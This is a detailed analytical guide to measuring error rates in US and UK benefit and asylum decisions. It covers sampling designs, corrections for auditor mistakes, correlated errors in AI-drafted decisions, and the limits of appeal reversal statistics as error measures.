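Equal groups are the better choice here because the auditor learns much more about complex decisions and loses little precision overall. But complex decisions make up half the sample and only a tenth of the caseload, so the results need weighting, as they did in the review of VA's survivors' claims. An outsider who sees only the raw error count can easily get the agency's error rate badly wrong.

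### Awards and denials

SSA's largest check of state disability decisions, the pre-effectuation review, leaves out denials. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires SSA to review at least half of state agencies' disability insurance awards before acting on them and, as far as feasible, to choose the awards most likely to be wrong. A similar requirement covers adult awards of Supplemental Security Income, which is for disabled people with little money. The law also allows SSA to review denials but sets no minimum number. A predictive model helps select the awards for review, according to SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026).

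In fiscal 2024 federal reviewers checked 354,496 awards, 51.3 percent of the total, according to SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*. They returned 4.1 percent to the states for correction, and SSA projected that 1.6 percent would become denials. For disability insurance, the same report states that reviewers found "no deficiency" in 98.3 percent of favourable decisions, even though they returned 4.4 percent of the awards as deficient. The 98.3 percent figure matches the share of decisions whose result did not change, so it evidently excludes deficiencies that states could fix without changing the result. All these figures describe only the reviewed awards. Because the model selects risky cases for review, the error rate across all awards is probably lower.

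SSA estimates that the 2024 reviews will save the federal government $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, about $12 for every dollar spent. Judging reviews by this ratio favours checking awards over denials, because correcting a wrongful denial costs the government money. A review of denials would look like a loss even if it corrected just as many errors.

SSA checks some denials as part of the sample it uses to score state agencies. It also runs a discretionary "targeted denial review", in which a model selects denials that resemble past mistakes. States must correct the errors this review finds, but those errors do not count against their accuracy scores. SSA publishes yearly results for its denial reviews, but they don't represent denials in general because the model selects error-prone cases.

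The scoring sample could still hide a problem with denials, because SSA's *DDS Quality Performance Standards* (2024) sets a single "performance accuracy" target of 90.6 percent for awards and denials together. Suppose a state makes 400 awards with 12 errors and 600 denials with 81 errors. Its combined accuracy of 90.7 percent meets the target, even though 13.5 percent of its denials are wrong, compared with 3 percent of its awards.

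*How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) cited federal reviews from 1977 and 1978 that found 20 percent more errors in states' denials than in their awards. The reviews covered Supplemental Security Income claims, including those made jointly with disability insurance, and the figures are far too old to describe SSA today. Mashaw's argument is less dated. If an agency mostly checks awards, its officials will learn to make fewer of them, and that is justified only if the agency has evidence that wrongful awards are more common or more harmful than wrongful denials. Federal reviewers now check roughly half of the cases in which examiners award benefits.

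An AI-drafted summary that leaves out medical evidence will tend to make a claimant look healthier. The resulting errors would mostly be wrongful denials, which the pre-effectuation review would miss entirely. The error rate measured by the review might even fall, since the claims that still succeeded would be the strongest ones.

VA's Inspector General has shown the value of sampling both grants and denials. VA OIG's *VBA Needs to Improve the Accuracy of Decisions for Total Disability* (2024) looked at human decisions on claims by veterans whose disabilities keep them from holding a job, and estimated that 74 percent of grants and 76 percent of denials had processing errors. Air Force Times (2024) reported that the errors led to about $9.8 million in overpayments and $84.7 million in underpayments. An audit of grants alone would probably have missed much of the money that VA owed veterans.

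### The painful scars audit

In October 2026, the Inspector General published a targeted audit of how VA rates painful scars. Auditors read 130 decisions, 70 of them grants and 60 involving increased ratings, according to Bureaucracy Times' *VA Watchdog Finds $5.6 Million in Disability Overpayments* (2026). They estimated that 38 percent of such decisions, or about 17,900 between June 2024 and May 2025, contained at least one error. Barrett's *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (2026) gives the same total. Human claims processors made these decisions.

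A general audit would have had little chance of finding this. The estimates imply about 47,000 scar decisions in the year, while VA completes about 3 million claims. A random sample of 456 claims would include about seven scar decisions, perhaps three with an error.

Targeting also helped the auditors find causes. In about 7,400 decisions, processors had accepted a veteran's report of pain without the physical findings that VA's procedures require. Processors said the medical examination form was confusing, and the form did not clearly separate complaints from findings. In another 5,500, they had used several diagnostic codes improperly, which can lead VA to pay a veteran twice for the same symptoms. VA's software warned about some such duplicates but not adequately about scars, and VA added a warning in April 2026.

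VA disputed the projections. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, pointed out that the auditors had found overpayments in only seven of the 130 cases. This is a fair criticism of any precise overpayment figure, because seven in 130 is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent. But the auditors reported the bottom of their range, "at least" 920 overpaid decisions and $5.6 million. The 38 percent error rate is based on many more errors. If the sample behaved like a simple random one, that rate is accurate to within about 8 points, and even the low end would still mean errors in three in ten decisions.

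The audit can't support conclusions about VA's other decisions, because the auditors chose to sample only decisions about scars. It also doesn't show how often VA wrongly refuses any compensation for a scar, because the sample contained only grants and increases.

### Before or after the decision goes out

An auditor who checks a decision before it goes out can prevent harm to the claimant, but everyone in the sample has to wait longer. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has checked randomly chosen drafts at this stage. Auditors who check afterwards delay nobody and can take longer over each file, but by then a wrongly refused claimant may have gone months without money.

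Mashaw compared checking decisions beforehand with checking them afterwards, using invented figures for SSA's hearing decisions. Out of 100,000 decisions a year, checking afterwards prevents 1,000 errors and checking beforehand prevents 2,000. Each error lasts 60 months, so checking beforehand avoids an extra 60,000 months of wrong payments or wrong refusals. If it delays 5 percent of cases by three months, it causes at most 15,000 months of late benefits, far fewer than the months of error it avoids.

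Mashaw conceded that the figures might be unrealistic, and the figure of 2,000 prevented errors is very generous. A 5 percent sample contains 5,000 decisions, so 40 percent of them would have to be wrong for auditors to prevent that many errors in the sample alone. Most of the benefit would have to come from officials learning from the auditors' feedback. Without that learning, if 5 percent of decisions are wrong, auditors would find at most 250 errors in the sample. Correcting them would save 15,000 months, exactly the number lost to the delay. Checking a random sample beforehand is therefore worthwhile only if the check is quick or officials learn from it. Targeting the sample lets auditors find more errors for the same delay.

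A good time to sample AI-drafted decisions is after the reviewer has signed them and before they go out. If reviewers know in advance which cases an auditor will read, they may take more care over those, and the sample will make their ordinary work look better than it is.

### Correcting for auditors' mistakes

All these calculations assume that auditors recognise every error and never see one that isn't there. In practice, an auditor has a sensitivity, which is the share of wrong decisions he or she marks as wrong, and a specificity, which is the share of sound decisions he or she passes. The observed error rate includes the real errors that auditors catch and the sound decisions that they wrongly mark down:

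observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose auditors report an error rate of 5 percent.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 100% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 98% | 4.4% |
| 70% | 95% | 0% |

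Auditors who miss three errors in ten can still overstate the error rate, because most decisions are sound and wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alarms than missed errors. In the last row, every error the auditors reported is a false alarm. The correction also widens the margin of error. With 70 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity, a margin of 2 points becomes 2.9 points, and any uncertainty about those two percentages would widen it further.

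To estimate sensitivity and specificity, an agency can have a panel of experts reread some of the audited decisions. These must include decisions that the auditors passed, since those contain the errors the auditors missed. Appeal outcomes are a poor substitute for the panel. SSA expects appeals to restore about 45 percent of the awards that its 2024 review turned into denials. Some of those awards may have been sound originally, but claimants can also win with new evidence.

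The correction matters most when an auditor compares AI drafts with human ones. Suppose 6 percent of each are wrong, and auditors catch 80 percent of the errors in human drafts but only 50 percent in AI drafts, because the AI drafts read more smoothly. With no false alarms, they would report error rates of 4.8 percent for human drafts and 3 percent for AI drafts. The software would seem to have reduced errors by more than a third, even though the true error rates were the same. An agency making this comparison needs a separate sensitivity estimate for each kind of draft.

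### Errors that come in groups

Hundreds of examiners make many different mistakes, some of which cancel out across a caseload. A drafting tool's errors can be correlated. If it can't read a certain hospital's forms, for example, it may make the same mistake for every claimant treated there.

A random sample of a whole year's decisions gives a fair estimate for that year even when results are correlated. Correlation causes trouble when auditors take their files in clusters, such as one week's output or a few templates, because the sample then provides less information than the same number of independent decisions. To find the equivalent number of independent decisions, an auditor can divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of files in each cluster and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 clusters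 of 20 files and a ρ of just 0.1, the 400 files are equivalent to about 138 independent decisions.

Correlated errors also make averages misleading. Suppose an agency uses eight versions of a drafting tool in a year, which is plausible given how often VA updates its Automated Decision Support. If seven versions had errors in 3 percent of cases and the eighth in 19 percent, the average would be an unremarkable 5 percent. A random sample of 456 decisions would include about 57 from each version, with around 11 errors from the faulty one and two from each of the others. The auditor would notice the difference only if the records showed which version produced each draft.

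The same goes for templates and case types, because a fault may affect only denials, or only claims involving mental illness. But dividing the sample by version, template and case type can leave too few files in each group. Eight versions, five templates and four case types make 160 combinations, with about three files for each. A sensible compromise is to record all three for every file, read extra decisions after each update, and look closely at any group with more errors than expected. Once auditors have found a repeated fault, they can often search every draft for it.

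#### Whether one system is easier to audit than many people

Testing one AI system can reveal something about every decision it touches, which isn't possible with hundreds of separate examiners. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that agencies can often reuse an evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight need not grow as fast as the number of cases.

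This method has worked on an ordinary calculator. VA had two versions of a calculator for special monthly compensation, an additional payment for certain severe disabilities (VA OIG, 2025). After a complaint about a web-based one, auditors entered the disability scenarios from the complaint and confirmed that the results were wrong, according to Dayton Daily News' *VA’s disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars*. They did not need to sample real veterans' claims, but test scenarios alone can't show how many veterans have the combination of disabilities that triggers the fault.

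The argument is weaker for generative AI. Unlike a calculator, a language model may summarise the same file differently each time, so auditors would have to run each test file several times. An update to the model can also make the results out of date. Caputo recognises this and proposes that agencies keep records of each version and go through a new legal process when a change is material. Testing the software alone also leaves out how the agency's hundreds of reviewers affect decisions, since they accept, edit or reject the drafts in their own ways.

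Human errors can be correlated too. VA OIG's *Review of Assignment of Noncompensable Musculoskeletal Joint Disabilities* (2026) examined decisions that rated joint conditions below the level that qualifies for payment. According to *Painful Motion VA Ratings* (Ioannilli, 2026), an article on a law firm's website, about half of those decisions misapplied the rule on painful motion, and the auditors traced the errors to years of inconsistent guidance in VA's claims-processing system. Auditors should therefore group human decisions by the guidance and forms that officials used, much as they would group AI drafts by version.

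### A simulation of AI-flagged review

AI can also help choose which cases to check. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate (overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits) is 6 percent or more. One way to lower the rate is to have experienced staff check cases before payment.

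The simulation used official audits of SNAP cases from fiscal 2022 to 2024 and compared three ways of directing those checks. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff search chosen parts of each case, such as earned income. Each part takes ten minutes, and staff have a 50 percent chance of correcting all the errors in it. In the second, generative AI flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub, and staff spend five minutes on each flag. In the third, staff check flags first, in order of risk, and then search cases without flags.

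Chohlas-Wood simulated an AI tool by creating flags from errors that the official auditors had already found. The simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80 percent of the errors that leave a trace in the file, that 80 percent of all flags would be real errors, and that staff would fix 80 percent of the real errors flagged to them. The simulated AI could not detect income that a household never reported.

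Of the 49 jurisdictions studied, 27 started at 6 percent or above. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6 percent, compared with 25 for risk ranking and 19 for AI flags alone. In the typical jurisdiction where both the combined method and risk ranking succeeded, risk ranking took about seven times as much staff time for checking. These figures leave out the work of building the AI system and correcting the errors. They also depend heavily on the assumption that a flag takes half as long to check and is more likely to lead to a correction. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary searches from 50 to 80 percent, risk ranking took only 2.8 times as much staff time.

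The assumption that staff fix 80 percent of real flagged errors is a guess about human review, and experiments with planted errors could test it. Chohlas-Wood also tried 60 and 100 percent. The last two columns of the table below follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they can be extended to lower rates.

| Real flagged errors that staff fix | Jurisdictions below 6%, AI flags alone | Jurisdictions below 6%, combined | Share of detectable errors fixed | Minutes of checking flags per error fixed |
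|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | 27 | 80% | 6 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 | 64% | 8 |
| 60% | 17 | 24 | 48% | 10 |
| 40% | Not simulated | Not simulated | 32% | 16 |
| 20% | Not simulated | Not simulated | 16% | 31 |

At 60 percent, the combined method still does well, partly because staff then search the unflagged cases. But they never search a flagged case for anything else, so when they wrongly dismiss a flag, the error stays. At lower rates, the main problem is that staff fix too few errors, even if each correction remains fairly cheap. A state with a payment error rate of 10 percent must eliminate 40 percent of its errors by value to reach 6 percent. AI flags alone can't achieve this if staff fix fewer than half of the real errors flagged to them, even if every error leaves a trace in the file.

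The simulation also treats each correction as independent of the others. A reviewer who misunderstands the rule on housing costs might dismiss every correct flag about it, and so might a whole office with the same bad guidance. Results could then be much worse in some states than the average.

The official audits sample only households that receive SNAP, so the simulation includes nobody whom a state wrongly turned away. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the simulation does not show whether AI flags would reduce wrongful denials. A state could get its payment error rate below 6 percent and still refuse food assistance to eligible families.

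## What appeal reversals do and do not show

Appeals reveal some of the wrongful denials that checks on awards miss. Auditors can also use them as evidence with little extra work, because judges have already reviewed the cases. An appeal body can replace a decision (a reversal) or send it back for the agency to decide again (a remand).

Reversal and remand rates differ from error rates, though people often quote them as error rates. Only some people appeal, and their cases may be stronger or weaker than everyone else's. Appeals also rarely reveal wrongful awards. For example, SSA's *Appeals Council Requests for Review FY 2025* counts only appeals by claimants. The appeal body may see evidence that the reviewer never had, and it applies its own standard, sometimes wrongly.

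### Ten thousand denials

Suppose an agency denies 10,000 claims, 2,000 of the claimants appeal, and judges reverse 800 of those denials. The judges have reversed 40 percent of the appealed denials, or 8 percent of all denials. No judge has reviewed the other 8,000 denials. Even if the judges were right every time, the agency's error rate would depend on how many of those 8,000 were wrong.

| Unappealed denials that are wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of all denials |
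|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,600 | 16% |
| 20% | 2,400 | 24% |
| 40%, as among appeals | 4,000 | 40% |
| 100% | 8,800 | 88% |

The appeal results are consistent with every row of the table. The true figure is probably below 40 percent, since people with hopeless cases have less reason to appeal. But other people don't appeal because they are ill, can't find a lawyer or miss the deadline, and their denials may well be wrong.

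Suppose that only 10 percent of denied claimants appeal the following year and judges still reverse 40 percent of those appeals. There would be 400 reversals, or 4 percent of all denials. The agency could report half as many reversals as the year before while making the same mistakes.

Reversals as a share of appeals can mislead too. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 people who appealed in the first year had weak cases, with a 10 percent chance of winning, and had not appealed. Judges would then have heard 1,500 appeals and reversed 750. The reversal rate would have risen from 40 to 50 percent of appeals but fallen from 8 to 7.5 percent of denials. Decisions would look worse by the first measure and better by the second, although they had not changed.

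Remands by SSA's Appeals Council fell by a fifth between fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2024, from 16,731 to 13,330, according to SSA's *AC Remands as a Percentage of all AC Dispositions*. But the council's remand rate rose from 10 to 18 percent because it completed fewer than half as many requests for review.

### The latest figures

The SSA figures in the table below are agency data on reconsiderations and hearings, as quoted by Empire Justice Center, a legal advocacy group. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026) compiles the VA figures from the agency's published results. Hennings is a former Board of Veterans' Appeals judge and now a partner in a law firm that represents veterans. The UK figure is from the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

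| Stage | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security reconsideration | 16% allowed | Reconsiderations, in data quoted in 2026 |
| Social Security hearing | 50% allowed | Hearing cases, perhaps including dismissals, in data quoted in 2026 |
| Social Security Appeals Council | 18% remanded | 73,834 requests for review, fiscal 2024 |
| Veterans' supplemental claim | 48% granted | 685,669 claims, fiscal 2025 |
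| Veterans' higher-level review | 24% granted | 283,975 reviews, fiscal 2025 |
| Board of Veterans' Appeals | 37% allowed at least in part, another 29% remanded | Appeals under the current system, including withdrawn ones, fiscal 2025 |
| Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims | About 80% remanded at least in part | Board decisions that veterans took to court, fiscal 2020 to 2022 |
| UK First-tier Tribunal, asylum | 39% allowed | Asylum appeals that a judge decided, April to June 2026 |

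The hearing approval rate depends on which cases the denominator includes. Chronicle Legal gives a rate of 57.6 percent for the year to July 2026, dividing 204,649 awards by 355,317 decisions. If the denominator for the 50 percent figure also includes cases that judges dismissed without deciding them, that would explain at least part of the gap.

SSA publishes a list of the reasons for federal court remands in Social Security cases. Each percentage is a share of all the reasons cited, so the list does not show how often courts remand cases.

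In the UK, judges decided only 45 percent of the 17,000 immigration and asylum appeals that the tribunal closed between April and June 2026. They allowed 38 percent of the appeals they decided, or about 17 percent of all those closed. Another 29 percent of closed appeals ended in withdrawal, which can mean either that the claimant gave up or that the Home Office withdrew its refusal. The tribunal struck out 17 percent because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9 percent a year earlier. Stricter enforcement of fees could reduce reversals without any improvement in the refusals.

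UK claimants seem to appeal much more often than the people in the worked example. Free Movement, an immigration law website, reports that the Home Office refused 75,354 people in the year to September 2025 and that the tribunal received 57,184 asylum appeals. These figures give only a rough appeal rate, because one appeal can cover a family and some of the appeals concern refusals from the year before. AIDA's *Overview of statistical practice* points out that the Home Office and the tribunal deal with different applicants in any one year.

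Following the same claims over time avoids that mismatch. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* (2026) reports that, for claims made from 2007 to 2022, the share granted rose by 20 percentage points on average between the first decision and the latest one. The rise ranged from 8 to 29 points depending on the year. If the share granted for a year's claims rose from 40 to 60 percent, about a third of the initial refusals ended as grants. This measure is a better guide to what happens to refused claimants than the tribunal's 39 percent, but some of those grants followed new evidence or a change in the claimant's country.

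### New evidence and changed facts

Grant rates in VA's two forms of internal review give some indication of how much new evidence matters. A supplemental claim requires new and relevant evidence, while in a higher-level review a more senior official reviews the same file. VA grants about half of supplemental claims and about a quarter of higher-level reviews. The difference doesn't measure the effect of new evidence exactly, because veterans choose their route, and those with a gap in their evidence should choose a supplemental claim.

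Both rates are imprecise measures of error. When a senior official finds that VA failed to help a veteran gather evidence, VA opens a new supplemental claim. Hennings notes that the published grant rate for higher-level reviews doesn't separate these cases out. The rate therefore understates the errors found. Supplemental claims also include cases that the Board has sent back, so one dispute can appear in the statistics several times.

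The facts of an asylum case can change before the appeal is heard. UK judges assess the danger to a claimant at the date of the hearing, which may be more than a year after the refusal. The Home Office's grant rate for Syrians fell from 98 percent in the year to June 2025 to 10 percent in the year to June 2026. When conditions or official assessments change that much, a judge can reach a different result from the caseworker without either having made a mistake.

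The wait itself can also make a claim more likely to succeed on appeal, according to the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025). Asylum appeals that closed in April to June 2026 took 72 weeks on average. Since 12 August, a 24-week timeframe has applied to some appeals, including those of people in asylum accommodation, according to GMIAU's *decision times for immigration and asylum appeals* (2026). If judges now allow fewer of these appeals, the shorter wait could be the reason.

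The delay also makes the 39 percent figure almost useless for judging the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool. An appeal lodged when the tool went live in late April 2026 would finish around September 2027 if it took 72 weeks.

### A different standard

The Board of Veterans' Appeals has the largest gap between an appeal rate and an accuracy score. In fiscal 2022 the Board reported that 91.9 percent of its decisions under the newer appeals system were free of error. Yet GAO found that the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims had remanded about 80 percent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. In a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *DAMA Chairman Luttrell During Oversight Hearing on Appealed Claims Decisions*, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked how the Board's score could be so high when only 5 percent of the denials appealed to the court were "legally correct".

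The Board's own score and the court's 80 percent return rate can both be correct. Hennings reports that veterans appeal 8 to 9 percent of Board decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, 80 to 90 go to court and the court returns about 64 to 72. The Board's score implies errors in about 81. These figures come from slightly different years, and the two groups of faulty decisions need not overlap. The 80 percent rate can't be extended to the decisions that veterans accepted, many of which were grants.

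The Board's score is also limited because its quality reviewers count only "undebatable" errors, while the court can also return a decision because the Board explained it badly. According to GAO, inadequate explanations made up about three quarters of the court's reasons for remand. Board officials complained that the standard for an adequate explanation is subjective and said that many remands come out of mediation, without a judge examining the case. Court officials said that when the two sides agree on a remand, VA is generally acknowledging a factual or legal error or a need for more information. The remands are therefore hard to dismiss as a technicality, even though the Board often reaches the same result again with better reasons. An auditor should count most of them as reasoning errors and wait for the new decision before judging whether the original outcome was wrong.

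Social Security has a similar pattern. In fiscal 2025, five codes for poor explanation, such as failing to explain how well supported a doctor's opinion was, made up about 40 percent of the remand reasons in SSA's federal court list. AI drafting software that writes fuller explanations might reduce remands even if it didn't improve the results, because the same wrong denials would be easier to defend.

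A remand can itself be a mistake. Unnecessary remands to VA's regional offices made up 31 percent of the errors that the Board's quality reviewers found in decisions made under the newer appeals system from fiscal 2020 to 2022. A regional office could therefore have decided a claim correctly and still have the remand counted against its record.

### Which judge hears the case

If two judges would decide the same appeal differently, the result can't be a reliable test of the original decision. Lawyers and other experts told GAO that inconsistency between Board judges is a problem. GAO recommended that the Board study how to evaluate consistency, but the Board refused. According to GAO, the Board argued that judges should be independent and that there "will and should be variance" in how they apply the law to individual cases. That is a fair argument against forcing judges to agree, but it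 doesn't justify the Board's refusal to find out how much their decisions vary.

There is also evidence that first decisions vary. Hennings cites a 2005 GAO finding that veterans received an average of $10,851 in New Mexico and $6,710 in Ohio, and later RAND research showing different grant rates across VA's regional offices. Differences between the veterans and their claims explain some of this variation. Hennings argues that the gaps are too large for those differences to explain fully, but state averages alone can't show how much of the variation comes from the officials and how much from the cases.

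Randomly assigning appeals can show whether outcomes depend on the judge. Suppose an appeal office randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of two judges, and one reverses 30 percent while the other reverses 50 percent. The cases were alike on average and the gap is far too large to be chance, so for at least one appeal in five, the result depended on which judge heard it. The true share could be higher, because each judge might be more generous than the other in some kinds of cases.

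Together, these judges reverse 800 of 2,000 appeals, as in the worked example above. Hearing all 2,000 alone, the stricter judge would have reversed about 600, or 6 percent of the 10,000 denials, and the more generous judge about 1,000, or 10 percent. An agency comparing two versions of a drafting tool could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the software if most appeals against one version happened to go to the more generous judge.

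### Using reversals well

Auditors can still learn a lot from reversals if they sort them by cause. The categories below are a proposal.

| Reason the appeal succeeded | What the auditor should record |
|---|---|
| New evidence | No error by the reviewer, unless the agency should have obtained the evidence itself |
| Evidence in the file that the decision ignored | A reasoning error, and a check of whether the AI draft left the evidence out |
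| Poor explanation | A reasoning error, with the outcome open until the agency decides again |
| A different view of the same evidence | A disagreement, counted separately from clear errors |
| A change in the law or the facts | No error at the time of the decision |

SSA's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the AC on Remands of RRs* already has separate codes for new evidence and for evidence in the record that the judge did not consider or list as an exhibit. The second code accounted for 4.6 percent of the reasons the Appeals Council cited in fiscal 2024. If judges start relying on AI summaries, this is the code to watch, because remands for evidence that a summary omitted should appear under it. A rise wouldn't prove that the software was at fault, since judges overlooked evidence before they had the software.

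Codes can also change when the rules do. In fiscal 2019 the most common reason for a federal court remand was that a judge had rejected a treating doctor's opinion without adequate explanation, at 15.9 percent. By fiscal 2023 that reason had dropped out of the top ten. SSA had replaced its rule on treating doctors for claims filed from late March 2017, and the older claims were gradually leaving the courts, so the drop doesn't show that judges had learned to explain their decisions better.

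#### Comparing like cases

At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, 13 percent of appeals with a hearing ended in denial in fiscal 2025, compared with 24 percent of those that a judge decided on the existing file. Some of this difference may reflect which veterans request hearings. Hennings, a former judge, thinks they tend to have stronger cases, fuller evidence and more help from lawyers. VA doesn't publish outcomes by type of representation, which would help to test this opinion.

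The same problem affects any comparison between AI-drafted and human-drafted decisions. If an agency uses the software for simple claims first, those decisions may survive appeal more often whatever the quality of the drafts. Auditors should compare claims of the same type that went to the same appeal body. Better still, the agency can choose at random which claims get an AI draft. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues could use later appeals to test the Board's quality reviews because cases were selected for review at random. They found that the reviews did not help.

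A fair comparison also requires decisions of the same age. According to SSA's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program*, early counts of appeals may be too low because some claimants still have time to file. Early allowance rates tend to be too high because SSA generally processes allowances faster than denials. Decisions drafted with a tool introduced six months ago will therefore have few appeals, and claimants may have won an unusually large share of those already decided. Comparing the results for each version of the tool 18 months after the decisions would be fairer but slower.

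#### Linking reversals to drafts

To find out whether a draft caused an error, the auditor needs the appeal result, the signed decision, the original draft and the software version in one record. Such a record is hard to assemble. The National Audit Office found that the UK government could not track a case through the Home Office and the tribunals with a single identifier. In late 2025 a minister told Parliament that the Home Office could not publish its own asylum appeals data from April 2023 onwards because it was moving to a new casework system, according to Parallel Parliament's *Immigration*. VA OIG's *VA Can Strengthen Appeals Processing and Tracking by Improving Caseflow Program Management* (2025) found problems with the reporting and general operation of Caseflow, VA's appeals tracking system.

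Linking the stages of a claim is possible but laborious. Each year, SSA builds a file that follows Supplemental Security Income claims from application through appeal, which takes about 200 steps and two to four months. The published description doesn't mention AI drafts or software versions, so an agency would have to save those when it makes the decision.

#### Reading denials that nobody appealed

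Auditors can estimate how many of the 8,000 unappealed denials in the worked example were wrong by reading a random sample of them. Suppose they read 400 and find 40 wrong, or 10 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That implies roughly 800 wrong denials in total, with a range of about 565 to 1,035.

Adding these to the 800 reversals, for an error rate of 16 percent, would mix two definitions of error, because the judges may have seen new evidence and the auditors did not. The auditors should also read a sample of the appealed cases, using only the evidence that the reviewer had. Suppose they estimate that half of the 800 reversed denials were wrong on that evidence, as were 5 percent of the 1,200 that judges upheld. The total is then 400 + 60 + 800 = 1,260 wrong denials, or 12.6 percent, and nearly two thirds of them were never appealed.

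### When software drafts the refusal letter

A refusal letter can affect whether the claimant appeals. If an AI-drafted letter sounds thorough and certain, someone with a good case may give up. A clearer letter could also encourage an appeal by showing the claimant what evidence the agency overlooked or explaining how to appeal. An obvious invention, such as a job the claimant never had, might prompt an appeal that a vague human letter would not.

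Suppose new letters reduce appeals in the worked example from 20 to 15 percent of denials, and judges still reverse 40 percent of the decisions appealed. Reversals fall from 800 to 600, so the agency's figures improve, but 200 people who would have won on appeal get nothing. If the letters instead raised appeals to 25 percent, reversals would rise to 1,000 and the agency would look worse, even though 200 more people would get what judges thought they were owed.

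The SSA, VA and UK appeal figures above do not separate AI-drafted letters from others, so they can't be used to measure either effect. An agency could do so by randomly assigning denied claimants to receive either an AI-drafted letter or one written by staff, with the same information about appeal rights in both. Detecting a fall in appeals from 20 to 18 percent would take about 6,000 letters in each group, but this would be little work because the agency would only have to count the appeals. It would then need to audit some of the unappealed denials in each group to learn whether those claimants had been wrongly refused.

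## How production quotas change review

When an audit or appeal finds a wrong draft, a reviewer has already missed the error. That reviewer may have had four hours for the case or only a few minutes. Auditors can estimate the time available by dividing the reviewer's paid hours by the number of cases the quota requires.

### Minutes per case

The table assumes 2,080 paid hours a year and an eight-hour day. It doesn't deduct leave, training or meetings, so reviewers have less time than it shows.

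| Reviewers | Quota or actual pace | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security judges | 500 to 700 cases a year | 250 to 178 |
| Immigration judges, 2018 to 2021 | 700 cases a year | 178 |
| Immigration judges, reported practice in 2026 | 4 to 6 hearings a day | 120 to 80 |
| Immigration judges, actual pace in fiscal 2026 | About 1,310 cases a year | 95 |
| Top attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals | 4 draft decisions a week, up from 3 | 600, down from 800 |

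SSA set its judges' quota in 2007 and had never formally reviewed it, according to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021). SSA officials said the agency had looked at past output, but it kept no record of the data. In the three preceding years, only 34 to 43 percent of judges had reached 500 cases, though these percentages include judges who worked part of the year. Federal law bars SSA from formally rating its judges, so it enforces the quota in other ways. Judges who average fewer than 50 scheduled hearings a month can lose permission to telework, and SSA can issue directives and seek formal discipline.

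Of the 54 judges who answered GAO's survey, 47 said the quota was too high. The respondents came from only six offices and had an obvious interest in a lower quota, but the growth in hearing files supports their view. The average file grew from 166 pages in fiscal 2008 to 940 in fiscal 2020, while the quota stayed the same. A judge who decided 500 cases a year and did nothing but read would have had 90 seconds a page in 2008 and 16 seconds in 2020. At 30 seconds a page, the 638 pages of medical records alone would take more than five hours. The judge has about four hours for the whole case, including the hearing, the instructions to the decision writer and the editing.

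Judges don't need to read every page at the same speed. Some pages are duplicates, and SSA officials told GAO that many judges have found efficient ways to review long files within the rules. The judges replied that a few sentences in hundreds of pages of notes can change the result. A summary could easily omit those sentences. SSA tried human summaries in fiscal 2016, when senior attorneys condensed files with more than 1,000 medical pages. It suspended the pilot that December so offices could work on a backlog of unwritten decisions, and it never had enough data to tell whether the summaries helped.

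US immigration judges had a similar quota from 2018 to 2021, which required 700 completed cases a year with fewer than 15 percent sent back on appeal (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges*). The current rules are less clear. *DOJ pushes immigration judges to deny asylum in new training* (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg Law article, attributes a requirement of four to six cases a day to metrics from September 2025. But *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025), which set those metrics, includes no daily number and applies them to whole courts. It adds that EOIR was not reinstating individual measures "at the present time". Managers or trainers may well be asking for that daily number, but an auditor should record it as reported practice rather than written policy.

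Most of the nine written metrics concern speed, and none measures whether decisions are right. For example, courts should complete 95 percent of removal cases involving detained people within 60 days, and 95 percent of full hearings on the first scheduled date. A judge who adjourns a hearing to obtain a missing medical report makes the second target harder to meet.

Immigration judges are working much faster than the old quota required. EOIR (2026) reported nearly 974,000 completed cases in fiscal 2026. In *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), TRAC, a research organisation that analyses court records, counted 743 judges who decided asylum cases that year. That gives about 1,310 cases per judge, although many did not serve the full year.

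VA claims processors also have a quota, according to *#VAFail*, a page by the advocacy group Concerned Veterans for America. Where staff earn production credits for finished work, an auditor can calculate the time allowed for a case by dividing its credits by the credits required per day and multiplying by 480 minutes. If a claim earns one credit and the processor needs four a day, the processor has two hours per claim. The auditor should also check whether longer files earn more credit, because otherwise the processor has the same two hours whether the file is 50 pages or 5,000.

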